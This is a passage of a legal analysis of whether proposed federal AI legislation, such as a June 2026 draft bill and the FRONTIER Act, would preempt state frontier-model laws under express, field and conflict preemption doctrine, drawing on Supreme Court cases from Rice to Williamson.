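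It is unsettled how directly a state law must regulate development before the clause applies. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found no existing preemption statute that uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no court has interpreted it. He considers it narrower than "relating to", which can cover any law with some connection to the subject, but broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on commercial email, which depends on the state law's text alone. He thinks courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, so that states could not avoid preemption through clever drafting.

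A state could answer by quoting the draft's findings, where the stated purpose is to preempt state regulation "specifically targeting" model development. A law can affect development without targeting it. But courts normally use findings to interpret an unclear clause, not to replace its words, and a court might think "regulating" is clear enough.

Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt the law that replaced Colorado's AI Act and parts of a Texas AI law, including its ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, gives a shorter list, with a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. It also says that generally applicable laws on child sexual abuse material would survive. Both accounts can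 be right, because a general ban on the material is different from a rule about building AI systems to produce it. The watermarking example suggests that even the sponsors expected the clause to reach some rules about what a finished product must do.

#### A duty to publish a safety plan

If a state requires developers to publish a safety plan, a developer could publish an honest one without changing how it trains anything, which suggests that this requirement regulates disclosure and not development. But the state frontier laws also require the largest developers to follow their plans, which cover how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it. The draft defines development to include that decision and imposes much the same duty under federal law, so a court would probably conclude that the state duty to follow the plan was displaced.

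The bill's effect on state incident reporting is less certain. The sponsors evidently meant to replace it, since they listed all three frontier laws as ones they would federalize. But the savings clause preserves state laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment". Someone may steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, months after release, so state requirements to report such incidents may survive.

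The FRONTIER Act removes most of this doubt. Its clause expressly covers disclosure of the "policies, procedures, frameworks, or practices" a developer uses to manage catastrophic risks, which is a fair description of a safety plan. The clause may not cover developers of smaller models, however. Although it refers to "an AI model" rather than a frontier model, the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, so a state could argue that it remains free to ask those developers for safety plans.

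#### A limit on deployment

Suppose a state forbids the release of any model that fails a certain safety test. This ban fits two descriptions in the June draft. The draft preserves laws governing "deployment, distribution, offering, or use", which seems to protect the ban, but it also defines development to include deciding, before release, whether a model meets a safety threshold.

Bullock would look at how the ban works, relying on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law stopped states from adding to its rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court held the sales ban preempted because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Similarly, a developer might be able to satisfy a release ban only by retraining its model.

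The comparison is good but not conclusive. The June draft expressly saves deployment laws, and treating every condition on release as a rule about development would leave that exception covering very little. After *Whiting*, a state could fairly argue that courts should give the exception its ordinary meaning. A rule against offering companion chatbots to children would be much less likely to be preempted than one that sets performance requirements a model must meet before release. Even the chatbot rule could be preempted if a company could comply only by changing the model's training.

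The draft also leaves unclear whether internal use counts as deployment. It defines "deploy" as making a model available for use, without specifying to whom, so a company that gives a new model to its own engineers has arguably deployed it. State rules on internal use would then survive preemption, because they would govern what happens after deployment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and providing it mainly for development or testing does not count.

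A simple ban on releasing dangerous models would probably fall outside the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, since it is not a rule about transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The clause might cover a state licensing scheme, because the auditing category includes requirements to obtain outside approval as a condition of release. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would forbid any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on that ground by another route. That limit applies to federal officials, as did a similar one in *Whiting*, where federal law stopped the Secretary of Homeland Security from making most private employers use a federal system for checking workers' status, but the Court let Arizona require it. A challenger to a state release ban would thus need another argument,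 probably implied preemption.

#### An injury suit

A person injured by an AI product has a better chance of keeping a claim against the developer. The June draft preserves "any remedy existing under the common law of any State", and Trahan's office says this includes product liability. The Supreme Court has interpreted similar language in favor of injured people. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a federal boat-safety statute barred states from enforcing a different safety "law or regulation", but the Court allowed a widower to sue over an engine without a propeller guard. A new state statute that let people sue only AI developers would be harder to defend, because it would be neither common law nor a law of general applicability.

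The savings clause begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only the section on preemption. Another section of the June draft makes licensed auditors immune from state and federal claims over catastrophic harm caused by models they have audited. The only exception is a federal suit for death or serious injury, in which the victim must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An injured person could sue the developer for negligence but not the auditor who had approved its safety measures.

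### Whether Congress must regulate AI companies itself

One objection to a bare moratorium is that Congress cannot forbid state AI laws unless it regulates AI companies itself. The objection relies on *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). New Jersey wanted to allow sports betting, but a 1992 federal statute barred states from authorizing it. The Supreme Court struck the statute down because Congress may not tell a state legislature which laws to pass or not to pass.

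The sports leagues had defended the ban as ordinary preemption. Justice Alito wrote for the Court that a preemption provision must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must be best read as regulating private actors, not states. The ban on state authorization gave nobody a federal right to take bets and imposed no federal duty on anyone who did.

A moratorium addressed to "States" looks vulnerable to the same reasoning. But Alito also discussed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which is also worded as an order to the states, forbidding them to enact or enforce laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. He explained that the Act in effect gave airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct", subject only to federal constraints. Congress had left fares largely to competition and did not want the states to regulate them instead.

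The objection therefore goes too far, because although Congress has to change the rights or duties of private parties, it can do so by freeing them from regulation as well as by regulating them. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium could have argued that it gave developers a federal right to build and sell AI without special state rules for ten years. Their case would have been somewhat weaker than the airlines', because Congress had regulated air fares for decades before it stopped, and it has never regulated AI in that way. Still, general federal law, including the ban on deceptive business practices, would have continued to apply to AI companies. A challenge based on *Murphy* would probably have failed.

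The Obernolte–Trahan bills are even safer from a commandeering challenge because they impose duties directly on developers and let state attorneys general choose whether to take part in enforcement. A bill that ordered states to repeal their AI laws, or made state officials enforce the federal ones, would raise the commandeering problem that led the Supreme Court to strike down the sports-betting statute.

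### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Even if Congress can preempt state AI laws, it still has to decide how much to preempt. A federal floor lets states set stricter requirements than federal law, while a federal ceiling prevents them from doing so. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained to Roll Call that the June draft turns the current floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling".

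Incident reporting is a small example of the difference between a federal floor and a federal ceiling. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft would have allowed developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Those states could keep their shorter deadline for reports to their own officials if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

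The sponsors argued for national rules in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One reason they gave, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), is that AI's risks do not stop at state lines. Representative Scott Peters made a similar case for the FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, presenting it as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". This argument alone supports a federal standard but not a ceiling on how strict state rules can be, because a federal minimum would also protect people in every state.

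The argument for a ceiling is more persuasive for rules about how developers train models. Since one model usually serves the whole country, a strict California rule on training also affects what people in Texas use, and Texans have no vote in California. Two states might also impose incompatible requirements on the same model. Congress may also be unable to pass any federal standard without a ceiling. Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered almost nothing in return. By June 2026 he had agreed to published safety plans and audits, and Trahan had accepted broad preemption.

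Bullock also argues that the federal government could oversee auditors better than the states can. Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers, but the companies pay their own auditors, and the state law doesn't explicitly empower any agency to write detailed rules for those auditors. He worries that auditors will compete to be the least troublesome. The Commerce Department could license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and remove bad auditors, which he doubts any state could manage. This too is mainly an argument for federal regulation rather than for preempting state law, since Congress could create a strong federal audit system and still let Illinois require more.

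Defenders of a floor can point out that the federal proposals drew on state law. Bullock found that some of the June draft's transparency provisions copy California's SB 53 almost word for word. Without SB 53, Congress would have had no tested text to copy. States have also moved faster than Congress, and the next few years may bring risks that nobody addressed in 2026. Bullock's main objection to the June draft was that it would block state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that legislators could not yet foresee. Under a floor, a state could also still act on its own if a federal agency enforced its rules weakly. Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety.

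How much a federal floor burdens companies depends on the kind of duty. The burden could be high for rules about training, but it is probably modest for disclosure, because the three state frontier laws are very similar and a company can usually write one plan that satisfies the strictest of them. A ceiling is therefore hardest to justify for published safety plans and incident reports, two of the three subjects that the FRONTIER Act would bar states from regulating.

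Bullock proposes a compromise called "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress displaces state duties only where it replaces them with comparable federal duties. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to this than the June draft did, and it leaves states free to legislate on children's safety and most uses of AI. An expiry date would help with the remaining problem of outdated federal rules, but it has to cover the right provisions. Under the June draft, the ban on state laws and the federal audits would have ended together after three years unless Congress renewed them. A better design would end the ban first and keep the federal duties in force.

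## Testing for field preemption

The third step is to determine whether Congress has reserved a whole subject to the federal government. A court must first define that subject, or field, and Abrams observes that courts often have to do this for themselves. Congress rarely occupies a broad field completely, but a court that defines the field more narrowly may find that Congress has occupied it.

### The two routes in Rice

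The usual test for field preemption comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), which also gave courts the standard wording of the presumption against preemption. A grain dealer named Rice complained to an Illinois commission that several warehouses charged unreasonable rates, favored some customers and mixed good grain with bad. Illinois had regulated such warehouses for more than seventy years. But these warehouses held federal licenses under the United States Warehouse Act, and their owners argued that the state could no longer regulate the matters in Rice's complaint.

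Justice Douglas described two main grounds for field preemption. A federal scheme may be "so pervasive" that a court can reasonably infer Congress left the states no room to add to it. Or the federal interest in a subject may be "so dominant" that courts assume federal law excludes state law on it. He cited *Hines*, the alien-registration case, as an example of a dominant interest.

The warehouse owners won mostly because of how Congress had changed the act, and less because of the number of federal rules. The original act of 1916 deferred to state law. In 1931 Congress removed the language deferring to state law, stopped requiring licensed warehouses to post a bond promising to obey state law, and made the Secretary of Agriculture's authority over them "exclusive". A Senate committee explained that bankers who lent money against stored grain could not keep up with the laws of 48 states.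 Douglas admitted that if Congress had only removed the old language, there would have been a strong case for keeping every state rule that did not conflict with the act.

The U.S. Supreme Court then asked whether the federal act regulated each matter "in any way". The act regulated nine of them, including rates, discrimination between customers and the safety of the buildings, so Illinois could not. For example, Illinois wanted to stop public warehouses from dealing in their own grain, whereas federal law only made them disclose it. Federal law displaced the state's rule even though a warehouse could have obeyed both. Illinois kept its power over three other matters that the act didn't cover, such as state approval of the securities a warehouse issued.

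Justice Frankfurter, dissenting with Justice Rutledge, thought the word "exclusive" protected only the Secretary's own limited powers. He complained that the majority had displaced a large body of state law before anyone knew what Illinois would require. His reading was possible, but Congress had tried dual regulation for fifteen years and then voted to end it. That was good evidence for the majority's view, and few challengers to a state law will have anything comparable.

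A challenger who relies on a dominant federal interest needs different evidence, such as a power the Constitution gives to Congress, a connection with foreign relations, or a long history of federal control. Abrams notes that this argument can succeed even where Congress has legislated very little. Patents and copyrights are a fairly clear example, because the Constitution gives Congress power over them. A state that set up its own patent office would lose a preemption challenge.

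In *Arizona*, the U.S. Supreme Court had evidence of both kinds for Section 3, yet the majority found field preemption only in alien registration. If it had defined the field as immigration as a whole, the Court could have decided the challenges to the other three provisions in a sentence, and it would have had trouble letting the status checks in Section 2(B) take effect.

### Nuclear safety and the business of electricity

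The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to build reactors under federal licenses. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven method of permanently disposing of their most radioactive waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that Congress had made the federal government the only regulator of "all matters nuclear".

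The utilities lost unanimously at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Justice White agreed with them that Congress had occupied a field, but he defined it as the radiation safety of building and running a nuclear plant. States could still decide whether they needed more electricity, what kind of plant should produce it and what it should cost.

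White had several reasons for drawing the line there. States had regulated electric utilities for decades. The federal nuclear regulator had no authority to decide whether a plant made economic sense, and White found it "almost inconceivable that Congress would have left a regulatory vacuum". Congress had also written two savings clauses that preserved state authority over the generation and sale of electricity and state regulation "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards", respectively.

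California could not, however, regulate radiation safety. White wrote that federal law would have preempted a moratorium based on safety concerns, and would preempt any state rule on how to build or run a reactor, even one with an economic purpose. The moratorium survived only because California had an economic reason for it. A plant with nowhere to put its spent fuel might have to shut down, at great cost. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this explanation without looking closely for another motive. It reasoned that legislators vote for a law for many reasons, and that a state opposed to nuclear power could refuse new plants one at a time on economic grounds anyway.

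Tarlock, in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, approved of the result but criticized the Court for giving little useful guidance on preemption. The criticism is understandable, since another state could have passed the same moratorium and lost because its legislators talked about radiation. Thirty-six years later, in *Virginia Uranium*, the justices were still arguing about whether a legislature's motive matters.

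Less than a year after the California case, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* whether federal preemption of nuclear safety regulation also barred lawsuits by people who had been harmed. Plutonium from a federally licensed plant had contaminated Karen Silkwood, who worked there. An Oklahoma jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. Kerr-McGee argued that a state that could not regulate nuclear safety could not punish a company for unsafe practices either.

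The justices rejected that argument 5–4, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984). Congress had created no federal remedy for people injured by radiation, and the majority found it hard to believe that Congress would have taken away state remedies without comment. Nuclear companies had feared ruinous suits under state law, so Congress passed a law in 1957 that limited their liability for an accident and helped cover it. That law would have made little sense if such suits were already preempted. The majority also required Kerr-McGee to show that Congress meant to rule out punitive damages, and the company could not.

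Justice Blackmun, dissenting, would have allowed compensatory but not punitive damages. A company that pays compensation can go on following the federal safety standard, whereas repeated punitive awards would eventually force it to adopt the jury's standard. He pointed out that the $10 million punitive award was 100 times the largest fine the federal regulator could impose for a single violation. Blackmun's argument is more consistent with the California decision, and the majority admitted to some "tension" between that decision and its own ruling, which it thought Congress had been willing to tolerate. Whether Congress has occupied a field of safety regulation is therefore a separate question from whether it also meant to end injury suits.

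### Three ways to draw the AI field

No court has yet defined the AI field. A challenger could define it as all AI, the safety of frontier models, or the security testing of models.

#### All AI

A field covering all AI would include hiring software, companion chatbots, insurance claims and fake nude images, which have little in common except the technology. The California utilities also asked for a field defined by a technology, and they lost despite having a comprehensive federal statute to cite. No comparable federal statute covers AI. Existing federal laws apply to parts of the subject, such as deceptive products or exports, and states have long had consumer protection laws.

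#### The safety of frontier models

Frontier-model safety is a more sensible field because it has a recognizable purpose, preventing catastrophic harm, and involves a small group of regulated companies. It is also the subject of the California, New York and Illinois laws that challengers most want to remove. But no federal statute yet requires a developer to publish a safety plan or report a serious incident. The test in *Rice* is whether the federal act regulates the matter in any way, so it cannot be met without a federal act.

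White's point about a regulatory vacuum also helps the states here. If federal officials have no power to make developers manage catastrophic risks, a court should hesitate to infer that Congress wanted the states to have none either. A challenger might answer that Congress prefers to leave developers alone for now, but Congress would have to express that preference in a statute, as it did when it barred states from regulating airline fares.

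#### The security testing of models

The federal government is more active in security testing. The June 2026 framework relies on classified cybersecurity tests and gives the director of the National Security Agency a central role. A state that tested whether models can break into computer networks would be working on much the same problem as federal intelligence officials.

Field preemption can apply even when a federal program is voluntary, as the testing framework is. The warehouse owners in *Rice* could choose whether to take a federal license, but those who did answered only to the Secretary of Agriculture on the matters the act regulated. Congress had made the Secretary's authority exclusive by statute, however. The testing framework rests on an executive order, and the president cannot reserve a field to the federal government on Congress's behalf.

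A challenger who won on this field would also not gain much, because requiring a developer to publish a safety plan or report an incident is not testing. The ruling would put a state testing program at risk, and perhaps a rule that made developers disclose the results of classified tests, though federal secrecy law would probably prevent that disclosure anyway.

An argument from export controls has the same problem. Congress has passed a detailed statute on exports, with licenses and penalties, and the federal interest in foreign trade and national security is obvious. A state that issued its own export licenses for AI models would very likely lose. But the field would be the transfer of technology abroad or to foreign nationals, as in the government's directive to Anthropic, and would not include what a company must tell Californians about its safety testing.

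Federal law therefore covers very little of the field if challengers define it broadly enough to include the state laws they dislike. Limiting the field to what the federal government actually does would exclude most of those laws.

### The argument from foreign affairs and national security

A challenger can avoid this difficulty by relying on a dominant federal interest, because the amount of federal legislation then matters less. The federal government treats the most capable models as a matter of national security. It has used export controls to restrict access to them, and it has begun talks with China about AI. A president who wanted to exchange information about serious AI incidents with China would have less to offer if state laws already forced American developers to publish it. Public reports might also show a rival which dangerous capabilities American models have and how well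 their developers protect them.

The Supreme Court has struck down state laws for interfering with foreign policy in this way. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000)* (2006) describes one such law, which Massachusetts passed in 1996 to protest human rights abuses by Burma's military government. The law generally stopped state agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, and it added 10 percent to the bids of companies allowed to compete under its exceptions. Three months later, Congress authorized its own sanctions and left some to the president's discretion.

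The Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law, although the state and Congress both disapproved of the Burmese government. *Supreme Court Rules Massachusetts Burma Law Unconstitutional*, a statement by the National Foreign Trade Council, the business group that won the case, quotes Justice Souter's opinion on Congress's "clear mandate" for the president to "speak for the United States among the world's nations". A challenger could argue that fifty state policies on frontier AI would similarly make it harder for the president to speak for the country.

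But in *Crosby*, the president's authority came from a statute about Burma. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in the case, *Natsios v. National Foreign Trade Council*, shows that the justices could also have considered whether the state law interfered with an exclusive federal power over foreign affairs, but they decided the case on the statute. Spiro (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law*, called these grounds narrow and doubted that the decision would be the last word on foreign policymaking by states. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2000), in *Foreign Affairs, Federalism, and Well-Meaning Mischief*, also thought the decision left important constitutional questions open. *Crosby* is not much help to a challenger unless an AI statute gives the president a similar mandate.

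*Garamendi* is more useful, because the Court found preemption without a federal statute and the state law was about disclosure. California required insurance companies to disclose information about policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust victims and their heirs could claim unpaid money. In 2000, the president reached an agreement with Germany. According to *American Ins. Ass'n v. Garamendi*, a U.S. Department of Justice brief supporting the insurers, the agreement recognized a German foundation with $5 billion to settle such claims. In return, the United States promised to tell its courts that American foreign policy favored using only the foundation for claims against German companies.

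In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the president's diplomacy preempted a California law requiring companies to disclose information. A FindLaw commentary points out that the law conflicted with a federal policy, not with an existing law or even an existing settlement. A lawyer challenging California's SB 53 could hardly find a closer precedent.

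Justice Ginsburg objected that no executive agreement or other formal statement of foreign policy disapproved of state laws like California's, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Supreme Court Rejects Calif. Holocaust Disclosure Law* (2003). She would therefore have let the law stand, and Justices Stevens, Scalia and Thomas joined her. Thomas was the only justice from that case still on the Court in June 2026, so a challenger cannot count on the current justices to read *Garamendi* broadly.

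Breedon (2007), in *Garamendi's Unspoken Assumptions*, argued that lower courts were likely to apply *Garamendi* too broadly because the decision took for granted a formal source of law, a connection with a foreign entity, and some sign that the executive branch means to preempt the state law. She was writing about state limits on greenhouse gases, but these three requirements also work well for AI.

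The third element is the easiest for a challenger to show, since the December 2025 order is openly hostile to state AI laws. The first two are harder to show. The order addresses federal officials, and the talks with China have not produced a published agreement on what developers must disclose. California's insurance law covered policies sold in Europe, some by companies whose claims the president had negotiated over, while the state AI laws mostly require developers to describe their own models and practices. An agreement with China on how to share incident reports could supply both missing elements. *Garamendi* would then seriously threaten state incident-reporting rules, though probably not rules on hiring software.

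Both cases concern conflicts with a particular federal policy, so they don't show that AI is a field closed to the states. *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) comes closer. The Court struck down an Oregon inheritance law that the state had, in effect, routinely used to criticize Communist countries. As the FindLaw commentary notes, the justices did not seem to require any conflict with federal law. But the Court objected to a state passing judgment on foreign governments, which a frontier-model transparency law does not require state officials to do.

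### The states' traditional powers and the presumption

The states' best reply is that a subject can matter greatly to national security without being exclusively federal. The nuclear cases support them, because Congress let the states keep authority over the economics of nuclear power and over injury suits, even though the technology began as a federal monopoly. Private companies have built most of today's AI, and largely state laws have always governed their products and their treatment of customers and workers. State power over employment can even extend to laws that touch on immigration, such as the California hiring law that the Court upheld in *De Canas v. Bica*.

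The presumption against preemption strengthens this reply, but how much depends on how one describes the state law. A state will say that its frontier-model law protects the public from dangerous products and misleading claims, as states have always done. A challenger will argue that the law regulates a technology important to national defense, an area in which states have no historic powers to preserve. *United States v. Locke*, the 2000 oil-tanker case in which the Court set the presumption aside, gives the challenger some support.

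The state has the stronger argument for most AI laws. In the California nuclear case, the U.S. Supreme Court cited the presumption because states had traditionally regulated electric utilities, even though reactors were new and had begun under federal control. A court should likewise be able to apply the presumption to a state rule on AI in hiring or on chatbots for children. The presumption is less certain to apply to a law about stolen model weights or help with building weapons. Public safety is a traditional state concern, but the federal government has also long handled these threats.

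Even a secure presumption against preemption can be overcome. Justice Douglas began with it in the warehouse case, and Illinois still lost on nine of the twelve matters. Under the presumption, the challenger must find clear evidence of what Congress wanted, and there is currently no federal AI statute in which to look for it.

### What a field-occupying AI statute would look like

A future federal AI statute could provide evidence of field preemption. Readers can check it for the features of the alien-registration scheme that the U.S. Supreme Court emphasized in *Arizona*.

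**Complete standards.** An AI act would need to be about as thorough as the registration rules, so that a developer who followed it had done all the government wanted on the subject. The FRONTIER Act might achieve this for transparency about catastrophic risks, but its express preemption clause would already displace state law there. The field argument would matter more for state laws outside that clause, such as a ban on releasing dangerous models. A challenger could say that the federal duties and the commerce secretary's emergency powers together cover catastrophic risk as a whole. The state would answer that Congress listed three subjects for preemption and could have listed more.

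The majority in *Arizona* thought that federal law made "a single sovereign responsible" for keeping track of noncitizens. Both Obernolte–Trahan bills would let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules, which makes it harder to argue that Congress wanted only one government involved. But Congress might still want states to help enforce a federal standard without writing their own.

If an AI act included a full set of penalties, such as fines and suspensions, and let federal officials decide when to use them, a state fine for the same violation would look much like Section 3 of Arizona's law. Some state penalties would be at risk even under a less comprehensive act. The U.S. Supreme Court cited an earlier decision that kept states from punishing companies for defrauding the federal drug regulator, so a state probably could not punish a developer for lying in a report to the Commerce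 Department. An injured person's lawsuit would be more likely to survive, particularly if Congress provided no federal remedy.

The statute's wording can matter as much as any of these features. Illinois might well have kept most of its warehouse rules if the federal statute had not included the word "exclusive". A savings clause like those in the Atomic Energy Act would weigh against preemption, and might keep the field narrow even if the federal rules within it were very thorough.

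## Testing for conflict preemption

A state AI law can conflict with a particular federal rule even if no preemption clause covers it and it falls outside every field Congress has occupied. The fourth step is to check for such a conflict by determining whether a company can obey both laws and, if it can, whether obeying the state law would obstruct a goal of Congress.

Congress has not yet passed an AI statute that would raise the problem, so this example uses a hypothetical one. Suppose a federal office must review every frontier model, and a developer may release a model once it has passed. The statute has no preemption clause and does not occupy the field. A state then bans the release of any model that poses an unreasonable risk of serious harm, and its attorney general sues over a model that has passed the federal review. Whether the state can enforce its ban depends on what else Congress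 wrote about the review.

### Impossibility and the stricter state rule

Avocados picked too early never ripen properly, and even experienced grocers have trouble spotting them. In 1925 California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8 percent oil. Federal marketing orders later set a different test for South Florida fruit, based on picking dates, sizes and weights. Some Florida avocados passed the federal test but failed California's, so the growers sued. The Supreme Court rejected their preemption claim in *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963).

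Justice Brennan's opinion gives an example of a real impossibility. If federal orders had banned avocados with more than 7 percent oil while California banned those with less than 8 percent, no grower could have lawfully sold avocados there. But the federal orders set only the earliest picking date, so growers could comply with both sets of rules by leaving the fruit on the trees a little longer.

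A stricter state rule usually passes the impossibility test because a company that meets the stricter rule also meets the looser one. A developer with 15 days to report an incident under federal law and 72 hours under New York law could comply with both by reporting within 72 hours. Impossibility arises only when one government forbids what the other requires, as when a state orders developers to publish the results of classified federal tests. Incompatible rules in two states would not be preempted on this ground because neither is federal law, though a developer might still have a claim under the dormant commerce clause.

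The growers also argued that a federal certificate protected their fruit from any stricter state standard. Brennan disagreed, noting that Congress had authorized "minimum standards". A committee of Florida growers and handlers drafted the maturity rules each year, and the Secretary of Agriculture had apparently always adopted them. Brennan thought it unreasonable to infer that Congress had let growers in one region take away other states' power to protect their consumers.

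Now suppose that the imaginary AI statute forbids developers to release a model until it meets "minimum safety standards". The state's ban would probably survive. Passing the federal review permits the developer to release the model but doesn't require it. The developer can obey both laws by making the model safer before releasing it, and the word "minimum" suggests that Congress expected some states to require more.

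Two remarks in *Florida Lime* complicate this answer. The Supreme Court called it indisputable that no state may "completely exclude" federally licensed commerce, although California had not done that. A state test that almost no federally approved model could pass would be more likely to be preempted than California's rule was. Justice Brennan also suggested that Florida, where the growers were, perhaps could not have used a higher standard to keep federally certified fruit from leaving the state. A state would therefore do better to regulate which models companies offer to its own residents than to stop a local developer from releasing a model anywhere.

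### Leaving the market

The Court held in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) that a company can claim it is impossible to obey both state and federal law even if it could avoid the conflict by not selling its product. Companies nearly always have that option, so impossibility would otherwise hardly ever arise.

Karen Bartlett took sulindac, a generic painkiller made by Mutual, for a sore shoulder. A rare reaction destroyed more than half of her skin or turned it into open wounds, and left her nearly blind. A jury applying New Hampshire law found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her more than $21 million. Justice Alito, in the opinion on FindLaw, read that law as letting a manufacturer meet its duty either by changing a drug's design or by strengthening its warnings. Mutual could do neither, because federal law required its drug to have the same active ingredient and label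 as the brand-name version, and the sulindac molecule is too simple to redesign anyway.

The federal appeals court had upheld the award because Mutual could have stopped selling sulindac. Alito, writing for a 5–4 majority, replied that in every case where the Court had found impossibility, the company could have avoided the conflict by stopping the regulated activity. He would not assume that a company must "cease acting altogether" to comply with both federal and state law.

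Justice Breyer dissented, joined by Justice Kagan. He thought it was not literally impossible for Mutual to comply, since it could leave New Hampshire or pay the damages. A state law that drives a company out of the market might still be an obstacle to a federal objective, but the company would have to show which objective and how. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, accused the majority of assuming that drug companies have a federal right to sell any approved drug. Alito denied this and agreed that federal law gives drug companies no "safe-harbor." He said that it only prevents them from taking certain steps to make a drug safer. An AI developer therefore cannot cite *Bartlett* for a general right to sell whatever a federal agency has approved.

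A second version of the AI statute would bring the developer much closer to Mutual's position. Suppose Congress lets developers release a model only in the exact form that the federal office reviewed, and forbids them to change the model or its safeguards without a new review. If the state says the model is too dangerous, federal law keeps the developer from fixing it.

The state would reply that its law only forbids release and does not require any change to the model, so the developer can comply by not releasing it. Sotomayor's dissent helps the state, because she treated state laws that "forbid what federal law authorizes" as raising obstacle preemption or some other form of preemption, not impossibility. But a ban on unreasonable risk works in practice as an order to make the model safer, much like the sales ban in *National Meat*. The developer would probably win under *Bartlett* unless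 the state could name a precaution that does not change the reviewed model, such as checking who the customers are.

A small change in the federal text would reverse that result. If Congress let AI developers add safeguards at once and report them to the federal office later, the state's ban would pass the impossibility test, as *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) suggests. Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost much of her right arm to gangrene after an injection of Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, by a risky method called IV push, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Supreme Court Decides Wyeth*. A Vermont jury found the warning on the label inadequate, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it. The manufacturer argued that it could not obey both Vermont and the FDA. The Supreme Court ruled against it 6–3, because a brand-name manufacturer, unlike a generic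 one, may strengthen a warning first and get the FDA's approval afterwards.

*Bartlett* may also leave room for states to make developers pay for harm without regulating their conduct. Alito distinguished New Hampshire's law, which held manufacturers liable only for breaching a duty, from "absolute liability", which merely spreads the cost of injuries. A pure compensation scheme for AI accidents would impose no duty that federal law could prevent a developer from performing, though it might still fail the obstacle test.

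### Whether Congress struck a balance or set a minimum

A company that can obey both laws has to show that the state law frustrates a federal objective. The dispute is often about whether the federal rule is a minimum, which a state may exceed, or a balance, which a state would upset by requiring more. Two car safety cases show the difference well because they involve the same federal statute and two versions of the same safety standard.

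In the first case, Alexis Geier sued Honda after she hit a tree in a 1987 Accord and was seriously injured despite wearing her seat belt. She argued that Honda was negligent for not installing an airbag. The federal standard for that year required only 10 percent of a manufacturer's new cars to have passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant, and it let the manufacturer choose the type.

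In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company, Inc.* (2000), Justice Breyer wrote for a 5–4 Supreme Court majority that the Department of Transportation had wanted a mix of restraint devices, introduced gradually. An earlier device kept cars from starting until drivers buckled up, and drivers disliked it so much that Congress stopped the department from requiring it. The department feared a similar backlash against airbags, which could injure children and would add about $320 to the price of a car. A mix would also show which devices worked best and give manufacturers time to develop cheaper and safer ones. A state-law duty to install airbags in all cars like the one in the case would have prevented that mix and its gradual introduction.

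The federal statute had a savings clause, under which complying with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Breyer held that the clause did not protect a suit that actually conflicted with the federal standard. A savings clause in an AI statute might have the same limit, so a state that finds one should still check whether its law conflicts with the federal standard. Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected to the majority's "unprecedented use of inferences from regulatory history and commentary", as the New York Times later quoted him.

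The second case arose from a 2002 collision that killed Thanh Williamson. She was wearing a lap belt in a rear aisle seat of a Mazda minivan, while two family members wore lap-and-shoulder belts and survived. A 1989 version of the federal standard let manufacturers install either kind of belt in that seat. Lower courts thought *Geier* barred a suit over the missing shoulder belt because it would take away the manufacturer's choice.

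The Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011) allowed the suit, and all eight participating justices agreed with the result. Breyer, again writing for the Court, examined why the department had left manufacturers a choice. The department believed that shoulder belts were safer, expected no public backlash, and had no interest in a mix of devices. It declined to require shoulder belts in those seats mainly because they would cost too much for the benefit. The choice was therefore not a significant objective of the standard, and a state could take it away. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* described the decision as trimming preemption in car safety cases.

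In both cases Breyer looked at the history of the standard, the department's explanation when it issued the standard, and the federal government's view during the lawsuit. Both times the Court reached the result the government's lawyers recommended, which gives an administration some limited influence over obstacle claims. In *Bartlett*, however, Breyer gave no special weight to the FDA's view, because the agency had expressed it only in court briefs, had not asked for public comment, and had changed its position from one case to another. If the Justice Department called a state AI law an obstacle in a brief, its view could easily have the same weaknesses.

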